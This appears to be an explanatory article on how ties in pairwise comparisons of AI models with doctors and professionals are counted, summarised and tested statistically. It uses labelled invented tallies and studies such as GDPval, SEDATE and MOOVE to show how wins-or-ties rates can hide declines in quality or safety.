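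*ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*, an article in The Decoder, cites an OpenAI chart in which the model's highest score was 89.9 percent, for instruction following. Neither the article nor the text of OpenAI's post explains what this is a percentage of. It could be the share of comparisons the model won, the share it won or tied, or the share of replies that physicians considered good, and each would support a different conclusion.

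OpenAI's text doesn't report the number of ties, the confidence intervals, the agreement between raters or the size of the panel. It also doesn't state whether the raters knew who had written each reply. The 3,500 figure counts reviewed responses, not questions or comparisons. If each conversation had one reply from a physician and four from different models, for example, 3,500 responses would cover only 700 conversations.

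None of the five criteria specifically covers avoidance of harm, although a dangerous reply should also lose on accuracy or helpfulness. The panel dealt with safety more directly by identifying failure modes, or specific ways a reply can go wrong. GPT-5.5 Instant had fewer than the physicians or the older models. In particular, it less often missed warning signs or the need for a referral, failed to ask for necessary background, or ignored local healthcare arrangements. Counting failures separately is a good safeguard because a clearly written reply that misses a warning sign still counts as a failure. But the text gives no number for any type of failure, so readers can't tell how large the difference was or whether a rare and dangerous type became more common even as the total fell.

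The panel's tastes may also have favoured the model. OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's answers using feedback from more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 example replies. OpenAI does not specify whether the panel came from the same network, but if it did, the model may have been trained to write the way the panel's members like.

The result also differs from that on HealthBench Professional, where GPT-5.5 Instant scored below the physicians on clinicians' questions. GPT-5.5 Instant may be better than physicians at answering the public and worse at answering clinicians, or physicians may have rewarded qualities that the rubric didn't score. We can't tell from the June figures which explanation is right without separate tallies of wins, ties and losses.

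## What a tie means and how it is counted

In the invented tally, 200 of the 400 verdicts are ties. Raters call ties for several reasons, some of which don't reflect well on the model, so the ties don't show that it did as well as a doctor on all 200 questions.

### What can produce a tie

| Cause | How it might arise with the nosebleed question |
|---|---|
| Both answers are good | Both give the right steps and the right warnings |
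| Both answers are bad | Both tell the user to tilt the head back |
| The difference is too small to notice | One answer explains the pinch slightly more clearly |
| The rater cannot judge | The user takes a blood thinner, and the rater doesn't know whether that changes the advice |
| The scale is coarse | The rater slightly prefers one answer, but the form offers only "better", "same" and "worse" |
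| The votes are split | One doctor prefers the model's answer, another prefers the expert's, and the evaluators record a tie |

A tally puts different kinds of ties under one label. Evaluators can separate some of them by offering more verdicts, such as "both good", "both unacceptable" and "cannot judge".

The scale alone can produce most of the ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 mark several answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different marks, and 66.5 percent of the pairs it marked were tied. The reference scores tied in only 16.1 percent of pairs. On a set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which answer was better cut ties from 59.8 percent to 3.9 percent. Where the marks had tied but the reference scores differed, the direct question nearly always produced a choice, and 78.5 percent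 of those choices were right. GPT-5 could therefore often tell apart answers to which it had given the same mark. A human expert may behave differently, but a doctor choosing among three options has an even coarser scale.

Levtsov and Ustalov produced the same effect deliberately. They took the abusiveness scores that nine programs had given to online comments and rounded each score to 0 or 1. After rounding, 88 percent of comparisons between the programs were ties.

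Split votes can create ties that no rater called. Suppose two doctors judge every pair and must each pick a winner, and each independently prefers the model's answer 60 percent of the time. Both choose the model in 36 percent of pairs and both choose the expert in 16 percent. They disagree on the other 48 percent, which the evaluators record as ties. The model's wins-or-ties rate is then 84 percent, even though each doctor preferred the expert's answer in 40 percent of pairs. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the individual votes or by having a third doctor settle disagreements.

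### Four summaries of the same tally

Let *W*, *T* and *L* be the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and *N* their total. Evaluators commonly reduce these counts to one of four figures.

| Summary | Formula | Invented tally | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins among decisive comparisons | *W* / (*W* + *L*) | 120 / 200 = 60% | When raters had a preference, how often was it for the model? |
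| Half-tie score | (*W* + *T*/2) / *N* | 220 / 400 = 55% | How often would raters choose the model if they settled ties by tossing a coin? |
| Wins-or-ties rate | (*W* + *T*) / *N* | 320 / 400 = 80% | How often did raters not prefer the expert? |
| Wins minus losses | (*W* − *L*) / *N* | 40 / 400 = +10 points | How far do preferences for the model outnumber preferences for the expert? |

A developer could truthfully put 55, 60 or 80 percent in a headline. The 80 percent figure, which sounds the most impressive, is the wins-or-ties rate, or 100 percent minus the share of losses. It counts a tie the same as a win, so it would not fall if some of a candidate model's wins became ties.

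The half-tie score equals 50 percent plus half of wins minus losses, so the two measures contain the same information. Both treat a tie as neutral. The model is ahead when its half-tie score or its share of wins among decisive comparisons is above 50 percent, or when wins minus losses is above zero. For the wins-or-ties rate, the break-even point depends on the number of ties, and in this example it is 75 percent.

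Leaving ties out can also mislead, because it hides how common they are. Suppose another model had 12 wins, 380 ties and 8 losses. It would also win 60 percent of decisive comparisons, but its lead over the experts would be 1 point instead of 10. For almost every user, an answer from this model would be as good as one from a doctor. The share of decisive comparisons won should therefore be reported with the number of ties.

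Readers can calculate all four summaries from the three counts, but they cannot recover the counts from any single summary.

### The sign test

The p-value of 0.006 given earlier for the invented tally came from the sign test, which drops the ties and tests whether chance could easily explain the split between wins and losses.

If there were 20,000 ties instead of 200, the lead would be only about 0.2 points, but the p-value would still be 0.006 because the test uses only the direction of the raters' preferences. Ties also leave fewer decisive comparisons to test, so a developer needs more prompts when ties are common.

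Adding half the ties to each side before running the test would be a mistake. The split would become 220 to 180 and the p-value would rise to about 0.05, because the test would treat the 200 ties as if each had been decided by a coin toss, adding randomness that isn't in the data.

### Models that give ties their own probability

The Bradley–Terry formula, used earlier to compare strong and weak references, does not allow for ties. Statisticians have extended it to include them in two well-known ways. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sets out and tests both. Here, *a* is the AI model's strength and *b* is the expert's. Each extension adds a number, *ν*, that controls how common ties are.

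| | Probability of a win | Probability of a loss | Probability of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper (1967) | *a* / (*a* + *νb*) | *b* / (*b* + *νa*) | The remainder |
| Davidson (1970) | *a* / (*a* + *b* + *ν*√(*ab*)) | *b* / (*a* + *b* + *ν*√(*ab*)) | *ν*√(*ab*) / (*a* + *b* + *ν*√(*ab*)) |

Rao and Kupper assume that a rater calls a tie when the perceived difference is below some threshold. A larger *ν* means a higher threshold, and *ν* = 1 means no ties. Davidson's model instead keeps the odds of a win against a loss at *a* to *b*, however common ties are.

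Both extensions fit the invented tally exactly. Under Rao–Kupper, the AI model is 1.31 times as strong as the expert and *ν* is 3.06. Under Davidson, it is 1.5 times as strong and *ν* is 2.04. They give different predictions for what would happen if raters had to choose a winner every time. Rao–Kupper predicts that the AI model would win 56.7 percent of comparisons, including about 107 of the 200 ties. Davidson predicts 60 percent, including 120 of the ties. The half-tie score gives the AI model 100 of them. One tally cannot show which is right, because all of these assumptions fit it equally well. The developer could find out by asking raters to revisit the tied pairs and pick a winner.

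Ameli and colleagues tested the formulas on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous AI models and choose the better answer. A single value of *ν* for all pairs of models fitted the ties poorly, with errors above 10 percent. Letting *ν* vary between pairs reduced the errors about a hundredfold. Some pairs evidently tie much more or less often than one would expect from the models' strengths alone.

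### Ties depend on the question

In both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows. With the values fitted above, two equal opponents would tie about half the time. If one were ten times as strong as the other, they would tie 20 percent of the time under Rao–Kupper and 37 percent under Davidson.

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked whether real ties behave this way. They used three sets of Chatbot Arena votes: about 106,000 on text answers, 24,000 on answers that used web searches and 30,000 on questions about images. In each set, between 30 and 40 percent of the votes were ties.

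Rating systems such as Elo treat a draw as evidence that two models are closer in strength than their ratings indicate. After each comparison, Elo changes a model's rating by *K* × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and *K* scales the change. If *K* is 20 and a model with an expected result of 0.75 draws, it loses 5 points and its opponent gains 5.

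Tang and colleagues went through the votes in order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. They tested four rating systems this way, once with every update and once without the updates for draws. Ignoring draws raised accuracy by an average of 0.5 to 3 percent, depending on the system, even though the systems still had to predict them. If draws were good evidence of equal ability, ignoring them should have lowered accuracy. The largest single gain was for Elo on questions about images, from 42.8 to 45.1 percent correct. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen results made almost no difference, so the gain did not come simply from making fewer updates.

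To find what did predict a draw, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 37 percent more likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty, and 35 percent more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Almost any model can answer a very easy question, and two correct answers to a factual question will often be the same. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Even among the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, draws were only 4 to 11 percent less likely.

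The raters were members of the public comparing two AI models, and the improvement in prediction was small. Doctors comparing a model with an expert might use ties differently. Still, the result weakens the usual interpretation of a tie, because a strong model and a weak one can tie on an easy question. A tie on the nosebleed question might show only that most competent writers would give the same advice.

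The mix of questions can therefore change a tally even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model has 60 wins, 40 ties and 100 losses on 200 hard questions, for a wins-or-ties rate of 50 percent. The developer then adds 200 easy questions, on which the model has 10 wins, 180 ties and 10 losses. The wins-or-ties rate rises to 72.5 percent, while the share of wins among decisive comparisons rises only from 37.5 to 38.9 percent. Wins minus losses goes from −20 to −10 percentage points, so the model also looks closer to the expert on that measure. Reporting results separately for easy and hard questions would prevent this confusion.

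### GDPval: wins and ties against professionals

GDPval, a workplace test by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, shows how much a result depends on the way it is summarized. The test covers 44 mostly digital occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from their own work, along with the finished product for each, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The researchers used 220 of these tasks for the published comparisons, and each took a professional almost seven hours on average.

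Other members of the same occupation then ranked the model's work against the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. The researchers collected three attempts by each model at every task and had three people grade each attempt, which gives 1,980 verdicts per model. The nine verdicts on each task are not independent, so the results are less precise than 1,980 independent verdicts would be.

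The 47.6 percent mentioned earlier includes both wins and ties. It is the rate for the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, which therefore lost more than half of its comparisons. The paper nevertheless describes models as matching or beating the experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit that figure. A chart shows wins and ties separately, but the text gives only their sum.

The paper defines "win rate" as how often graders rated the model's work better than the professional's, and lists 39.0 percent for GPT-5. But the news site CoinGeek reported that GPT-5 won or drew in 38.8 percent of tasks. A model can't win more often than it wins or ties, so the 39.0 percent probably includes ties despite the definition.

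The difference matters because the researchers used the win rate to estimate that a professional who tried GPT-5 first, and redid the work whenever it fell short, would work about 1.12 times as fast. Counting ties is reasonable for that purpose, since work as good as the professional's own doesn't need redoing. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the public GDPval leaderboard now reports the win rate and the wins-or-ties rate separately. Epoch AI's own chart shows the win rate by default.

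#### How serious the losses were

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked additional experts to rate the severity of a sample of GPT-5's losses. These experts judged the model's work acceptable but worse than the professional's in a little under half of the sample, too bad to use in about 26 percent, and catastrophic in about 3 percent, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. In the remaining 23 percent, they disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the model's work.

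GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of comparisons, so if the sample was typical, roughly 2 percent of all its work on these tasks was catastrophic. That could be an underestimate, because the severity ratings covered only losses. If the model and the professional made the same dangerous mistake, the graders may have called a tie, and nobody would have rated the mistake's severity.

#### Agreement when a tie counts as half

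To measure agreement between two graders, the researchers scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then subtracted the difference between the two scores from 1. Two identical verdicts therefore count as full agreement, a tie paired with a win or a loss counts as half, and a win paired with a loss counts as none. By this measure, agreement was 70.8 percent among human graders and 65.7 percent between human graders and an automated grader built on GPT-5. The automated grader did less well when it judged the work of strong OpenAI models.

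Half credit for ties makes agreement look higher. Two graders who gave verdicts at random, in the proportions of the invented tally, would score 63 percent. If they never called ties and chose each side equally often, they would score 50 percent. The 70.8 percent is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how many ties the graders called.

#### The latest score

In an update for the ICLR 2026 conference, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the top model had reached roughly 74 percent. This figure again counts wins and ties together, so the update's parity line of 50 percent is right only if there were no ties. At 74 percent, the model lost 26 percent of comparisons, so it won more than it lost unless ties made up 48 percent or more of the total. It was probably ahead, but its lead could be anything up to 48 points.

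Newer models may well do better. OpenAI still uses the GDPval test, and *The demand for frontier intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) links gains on it to faster growth in business use. But OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (October 2026).

The AI-judged version of the test uses Elo ratings instead. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* had Claude Opus 4.8 in first place with 1,890 points, 121 ahead of GPT-5.5. Under the standard Elo formula, that lead corresponds to a score of about 67 percent in direct comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. That could mean 67 wins and 33 losses in every 100 comparisons, or 34 wins, 66 ties and no losses.

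### "At least as safe" in the SEDATE study

The problem is more serious when the criterion is safety and the sample is small. In *SEDATE*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make a language model less aggressive without retraining it. Their software monitors the parts of the network that respond to aggressive text and reduces their activity when it rises. If that doesn't work, the software replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.

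Human annotators compared the resulting answers with those from a simpler method, which just instructs the model to respond safely. No expert wrote a reference answer. The annotators saw ten prompts in each of seven languages, with the two answers unlabeled and in random order. For each pair, they chose the answer less likely to cause harm or called a tie.

Basu and colleagues report that SEDATE was "at least as safe" on 76 percent of prompts and conclude that it is safer overall. The 76 percent combines wins and ties, which the published table doesn't separate. It represents 53 of the 70 pairs, which leaves 17 losses. The table below shows three ways to divide the 53 between wins and ties.

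| Possible result for SEDATE | Wins-or-ties rate | Half-tie score | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 wins, 0 ties, 17 losses | 76% | 76% | +51 points |
| 17 wins, 36 ties, 17 losses | 76% | 50% | 0 points |
| 0 wins, 53 ties, 17 losses | 76% | 38% | −24 points |

SEDATE could therefore be much safer than the simpler method, equally safe or less safe. With 17 losses, it would need at least 32 wins, and so no more than 21 ties, for the sign test to reach significance. The results for single languages are even weaker evidence. The rate ranges from 50 percent in Chinese to 90 percent in Italian, but each language has only ten prompts, so one changed verdict can move its rate by 10 points.

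The conclusion may still be right. An automated safety judge favoured SEDATE over the simpler method for all seven models and in all seven languages, on far more answers than the annotators saw. But Basu and colleagues added the human study partly because evasive or garbled text can score well automatically. The human study would have been a much better check if they had published the number of ties.

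## How ties can hide a decline in quality

Suppose the developer in the invented example trains a different candidate from the one in the example about clarity. This candidate answers the same 400 prompts, and doctors compare its answers with the same reference answers, again on accuracy alone.

| Accuracy (invented) | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins-or-ties rate | Half-tie score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
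| Current model | 120 | 200 | 80 | 80% | 55% |
| Candidate model | 60 | 264 | 76 | 81% | 48% |

The wins-or-ties rate rises by 1 percentage point while the half-tie score falls by 7. The candidate has 60 fewer wins, 4 fewer losses and 64 more ties. A win that turns into a tie leaves the wins-or-ties rate unchanged, so only the 4 avoided losses affect it. In the half-tie score, each of the 60 missing wins subtracts 0.5 and each avoided loss adds 0.5, so the total falls by 28 out of 400, or 7 percentage points.

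When the doctors had a preference, they used to favour the model by 120 to 80, and now they favour the expert by 76 to 60. A developer who published only the wins-or-ties rate would still report a slight improvement.

### The table of changes

Because both models answered the same prompts, the developer can look up the two verdicts on each one and count every combination.

| Current model's result | Candidate wins | Candidate ties | Candidate loses | Total |
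|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 50 | 64 | 6 | 120 |
| Tie | 8 | 180 | 12 | 200 |
| Loss | 2 | 20 | 58 | 80 |
| Total | 60 | 264 | 76 | 400 |

The verdict got worse on 82 prompts and better on 30. The candidate lost on 18 prompts where the current model had won or tied. It also won or tied on 22 prompts that the current model had lost, so total losses fell by 4, which hid the 18 new ones. The two separate tallies would be the same if the number of new losses were anything from 0 to 76. A doctor should reread the answers behind the 18 new losses first.

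Some verdicts would change even if the model stayed the same, because a doctor who judges the same pair twice does not always reach the same verdict. These changes should run about equally in both directions, but here 64 wins became ties and only 8 ties became wins, which is far too lopsided to be chance. Another 12 ties became losses and 20 losses became ties, a difference that could easily be chance and that favours the candidate if it is real. The candidate therefore beats the doctors less often than the current model did, but there is little sign that it loses to them more often. That may be acceptable to a developer who only wants to match doctors, but not to one who has promised that each new model will be at least as good as the last.

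The table is misleading if the doctors judged the two models under different conditions. For example, new instructions that encouraged ties would turn wins into ties without any change in the answers. The developer can prevent this by mixing both models' answers together and having the same doctors judge them in the same period.

Using the same prompts for both models also makes the estimate more precise. When two models tend to do well or badly on the same examples, part of the chance variation cancels out (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026, *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*). In the invented example, the uncertainty about the size of the decline is nearly 40 percent smaller than with two separate sets of 400 prompts.

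### Two unsafe answers that tie

Suppose the doctors who wrote the reference answers left out an essential warning on 20 of the prompts. The current model includes the warning and wins all 20 comparisons. The candidate also omits it, and the raters call all 20 ties. The wins-or-ties rate doesn't change, even though 20 more answers lack a warning that users need. In the table of changes, these 20 would look the same as wins that became ties because both answers were excellent.

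Evaluators can separate the two cases by replacing "tie" with "both good" and "both bad". Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, lets users reject both answers. In his AI Engineer talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), Peter Gostev of Arena reported that users comparing two of the 25 strongest models rejected both answers 17 to 20 percent of the time before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The share fell to about 12 percent after OpenAI released o1, and to about 9 percent in the latest period. It fell less in medicine, finance and law than in mathematics and physics. Users choose their own questions, which have probably become harder, so the figures may understate how much the models have improved.

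The extra option is useful only if evaluators count "both bad" votes separately from other ties. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a set of 140,000 conversations that does this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* converts the votes into scores, counting a tie as 0.5 and a "both bad" vote as 0, the same as a loss. Scale AI runs a similar site where users can choose "both good" or "both bad", but the ranking formula in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) has only one value for ties, 0.5. If 40 of the candidate's 264 ties were "both bad", its half-tie score would be 48 percent with every tie counted as 0.5 and 43 percent with those 40 counted as 0.

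A "both bad" option still misses some unsafe answers, because one unsafe answer can beat another, so evaluators also need to ask whether each answer is acceptable on its own.

### Two models that tie with the reference but not with each other

Suppose a good answer contains four warnings. The current model gives all four, the doctor gives three and the candidate model gives two. A rater who thinks one minor warning makes no real difference will rate each model as tied with the doctor. The same rater may well prefer the current model's answer when comparing the two models directly, because their answers differ by two warnings.

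The 180 prompts on which both models tied could include many such cases. If doctors compared the models directly on those prompts, they might prefer the current model on 50, prefer the candidate on 20 and call a tie on 110. Neither the separate tallies nor the table of changes would show the candidate's 30-prompt deficit.

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When a judge's preferences are intransitive, two models' results against a common opponent don't reliably predict which of the two would win a direct comparison. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested AI judges on groups of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences contradicted one another on 4 to 8.5 percent of prompts, most often when all three models were of similar quality, as successive versions of one model often are. GPT-3.5-Turbo's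 did so on 21 to 23 percent. When results were averaged over all prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, the contradictions never produced a cycle in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. But they did make the ranking depend on which model was the common opponent.

Those judges are long out of date, but newer evidence suggests that careless judging isn't the only problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports repeated tests of seven models on tasks such as comparing jokes or the populations of cities. No single ranking could explain the models' contradictory choices, even after allowing for random noise and the order of the options. Doctors may be more consistent, but even a consistent rater who ignores small differences could produce the result in the example with the four warnings.

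The remedy is to compare the two models directly. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) recommends this whenever there are three models or fewer. In that study, AI judges compared 22 models by judging each against a common opponent. The study measured how often two models received different verdicts on the same prompt, which helps to separate them. The share was 45 percent when the opponent was o3, the strongest model in the group, and 61 percent when it was o3-mini, the best choice. In the invented table it is only 28 percent (112 of 400 prompts), partly because the doctors have three possible verdicts and the AI judges had five.

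Direct comparison doesn't show whether the better model is good, so it can't replace the reference answers. Landesberg also warns that comparing answers side by side can amplify some of a judge's biases.

### Small declines that add up

Suppose each new release turns 12 of the model's wins into ties and changes nothing else.

| Invented tallies | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins-or-ties rate | Wins minus losses |
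|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 120 | 200 | 80 | 80% | +10 points |
| Release 1 | 108 | 212 | 80 | 80% | +7 points |
| Release 2 | 96 | 224 | 80 | 80% | +4 points |
| Release 3 | 84 | 236 | 80 | 80% | +1 point |
| Release 4 | 72 | 248 | 80 | 80% | −2 points |
| Release 5 | 60 | 260 | 80 | 80% | −5 points |

Each release is 3 points worse than the one before, which is within the 5-point margin. With enough prompts to measure such small declines precisely, all five releases would pass. But the fifth is 15 points worse than the original model, even though the wins-or-ties rate stayed the same throughout.

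Drug researchers call this biocreep. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial. A smaller margin slows the decline but doesn't stop it. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of drug trials, concluded that, on average, the margins researchers chose did not prevent the decline. It also suggests that some researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the cost of a large trial.

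#### Raters who don't notice

Biocreep gets worse when a test makes real differences harder to detect. In a drug trial, this happens when patients switch to the other treatment. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 percent of patients switch, the chance of accepting an inferior drug can rise from the intended 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent.

Inattentive raters have a similar effect. Suppose tired doctors call a tie on half the pairs for which they would otherwise have picked a winner. The current model's tally becomes 60 wins, 300 ties and 40 losses, and the candidate's becomes 30, 332 and 38. Both wins-or-ties rates rise to about 90 percent, and the gap between the models in wins minus losses shrinks from 14 percentage points to 7.

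AI judges can make the same mistake. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small models choose the more relevant of two search results. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the model's choice changed with the order. The models chose the worse result in both orders in only 4 to 10 percent of cases, but tied in 24 to 45 percent. In nearly a third of the pairs that should have been easiest, they treated an unacceptable result as equal to one of the best. A rater who overlooks a fault will often record a tie rather than a win for the worse answer, so someone who reads ties as a sign of quality will be wrongly reassured.

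*Through the looking glass* explains that a drug trial that can't distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one may likewise find "no difference" and count as a success. The European Medicines Agency therefore suggests adding a placebo group where possible, although withholding treatment from patients is often unethical. AI developers can run a similar check without this problem by mixing in answers from an older model that they know to be worse. If the raters call those ties too, the test is not sensitive enough.

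#### Which older model to keep

An older model can also serve as an anchor, a fixed point of comparison for every later release. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated several ways of choosing an anchor. A simulated manufacturer repeatedly updated a diagnostic program, with a margin of 5 points on each of two measures of accuracy. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between them, so both fell by 1.25 points every two updates. Comparing each update only with the last approved version let the program become significantly worse on both measures.

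Comparing updates only with the original version failed in a different way. In a second simulation, the program improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. By then the original was such a low standard that almost any update passed, including bad ones. The researchers' own methods avoided biocreep by requiring each update to pass against every version approved so far, but these stricter tests also delay some good updates. In the second simulation, comparing updates only with the last approved version gave the best average performance.

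For a language model, testing against every earlier version would take too much of the doctors' time. A practical compromise is to test each candidate against the current model and the best model released so far. The original reference answers can also serve as a fixed comparison, if the developer compares each new tally with both the first and the latest. But the original model or the reference answers may become too easy to beat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that very strong and very weak models both made poor common opponents because the results were too one-sided.

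### Losses that become more serious

In a tally, a slightly vague answer and a dangerous one each count as one loss. Suppose doctors grade every losing answer in the example by the harm it could cause.

| Losses to the reference answers (invented) | Minor | Serious | Dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 62 | 16 | 2 | 80 |
| Candidate model | 44 | 22 | 10 | 76 |

The candidate loses less often, but its dangerous losses have risen from 2 to 10. These numbers are small, so doctors should read all 12 answers before anyone draws a conclusion from the totals.

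Some evaluators already grade verdicts, but usually by how strongly the judge prefers one answer. The AI judges used by Don-Yehiya and colleagues could call a win or loss "slight" or "clear", a distinction the usual win rate discards. They estimated that keeping it would reduce the number of prompts needed to detect a small difference from 1,143 to 930.

However, the strength of a preference doesn't measure the severity of an error. A badly incomplete answer can lose clearly without hurting anyone, while a misplaced decimal point in a dose barely changes the text but can cause serious harm. Doctors should therefore grade what would happen if the user followed the advice. GDPval (Patwardhan et al.) graded a sample of GPT-5's losses by severity, but a developer looking for a regression needs grades for both the old model and the new one.

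### A decline in one group of prompts

Suppose 40 of the 400 prompts concern medicines for children. The current model has 12 wins, 20 ties and 8 losses on these prompts, and another candidate has 6 wins, 18 ties and 16 losses. Wins minus losses falls from +10 to −25 points, a decline of 35. If nothing changes on the other 360 prompts, the overall decline is only 3.5 points, which is within the margin. Adding 400 easy prompts on which both models tie would reduce the overall decline to 1.75 points.

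Evaluators can check for a hidden decline by tallying each important group separately, but the release decision also depends on how they read those tallies. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that improved 31 groups of test examples and made one group worse by slightly more than the allowed margin, with 512 examples in each group. The update passed in 99.7 percent of trials under a rule that approved it unless a test detected harm, and in 2.6 percent under a rule that required evidence of non-inferiority in every group.

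The stricter rule needs a lot of data. When the researchers tried it on a public dataset of digits, the rule kept the old model every time, even when the new one was more accurate on average, because there were too few examples to show that every group was safe. A developer is better off choosing a few groups where a decline would do real damage, and choosing them before seeing the results. Anyone who searches through enough groups afterwards will find one that seems to have got worse by chance.

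### What each check costs

Most of these checks need little extra work.

| How the decline is hidden | Check | Extra work in the 400-prompt example |
|---|---|---|
| Wins become ties | Table of changes | None, if both models answered the same prompts |
| Both answers are unsafe | "Both good" and "both bad" options, and an acceptability question | One short judgment per answer |
| Both models tie with the reference | Direct comparison of the two models | 400 verdicts, or 180 if limited to prompts on which both tied |
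| Small declines add up | A fixed older model as an anchor | Up to 400 verdicts per release |
| Losses become more serious | Severity grades | One grade for each of the 156 losses |
| One group of prompts gets worse | Separate tallies | None, if each group has enough prompts |

Limiting the direct comparison to the 180 tied prompts saves time, but the result can't be reported as the candidate's overall record against the current model.

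### Why raters should still be allowed to call a tie

Evaluators could avoid many of these problems by banning ties. *CARE* (2026), for example, includes instructions that forbid an AI judge from calling a tie. If two answers are very close, the judge must still call one of them "slightly better".

A doctor who sees no difference then has to choose anyway. If doctors chose at random on the candidate's 264 ties, the candidate would still win about 48 percent of comparisons on average, but the guesses would widen the confidence interval from about 3 points either side to about 5.

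Doctors may also choose by style, which is worse because the errors don't cancel out. Suppose the candidate writes longer answers than the experts and doctors pick the longer one in 60 percent of the tied pairs. The candidate then wins about 218 of the 400 comparisons, or 55 percent. The current model would score the same if its own ties split evenly, so the 7-point decline would not show. In Scale AI's data, an answer won 20 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than the other answer and 67 percent when it was 2,000 tokens longer, though better content may explain some of the difference.

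A tie is at best weak evidence that two models are equally good. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. The median tie rate was 11.4 percent across all pairs and 21.1 percent among closely matched ones. But when Tang and colleagues used the models' overall ratings, they found hardly any link between ties and how closely matched the models were.

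Researchers who test sound quality also have to decide whether to allow ties. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) argues for a "no preference" option because it separates recordings that sound alike from recordings that listeners disagree about. The option tends to make results more precise, but an international standard for paired comparisons excludes it, and researchers still debate its effects.

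Evaluators can get most of the benefits of both methods by letting doctors call a tie and then asking which answer they would choose if they had to. If the evaluators record the second verdict separately, a consistent preference among the ties can reveal a small decline, and the evaluators can check whether the doctors are simply choosing the longer answer.

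## Whether the preferred answer is the safer one

A doctor who picks the better of two answers weighs safety against clarity, detail and other qualities. The doctor may choose the safer answer, or may see no difference in safety and choose the more thorough one. Elhassan and colleagues studied how often each happens, using data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians compare and rate AI models' answers to medical questions.

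### The MOOVE study

More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models, without knowing which model had written which answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −2 meant an answer was dangerous or seriously misleading, and −1 meant it had notable problems, such as leaving out an important restriction. Elhassan and colleagues counted both ratings as failures.

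They then used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the clinicians' choices into a preference score for each model. The table shows six of the models.

| Rank by preference | Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% |
| 3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% |
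| 12 | GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% |

Clinicians liked OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B best, but it had the highest failure rate. Llama 3.3 70B, which came second to last in preference, failed less than half as often. Newer models may well fail less than any of these.

In 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who chose between the two answers had also rated both.

| Clinician's rating of the chosen answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
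|---|---|---|
| Higher than the rejected answer | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

The chosen answer was no safer than the rejected one in 46.0 percent of comparisons. In 19.8 percent, it was no better on any of the safety-related criteria, which also included clinical reasoning and the handling of uncertainty. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

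### Length, clarity and completeness

The preferred answers also tended to be longer. To find out what might explain the choices, the researchers tried to predict them from different sets of information about the two answers. They measured the quality of each prediction with a pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the predictions) / (log-likelihood of guessing by coin toss)

A value of 0 means the information predicts choices no better than a coin toss, and 1 means it predicts every choice perfectly. The table's last column converts the results into the typical probability (geometric average) that the predictions gave to the clinician's actual choice. Elhassan and colleagues did not publish that conversion.

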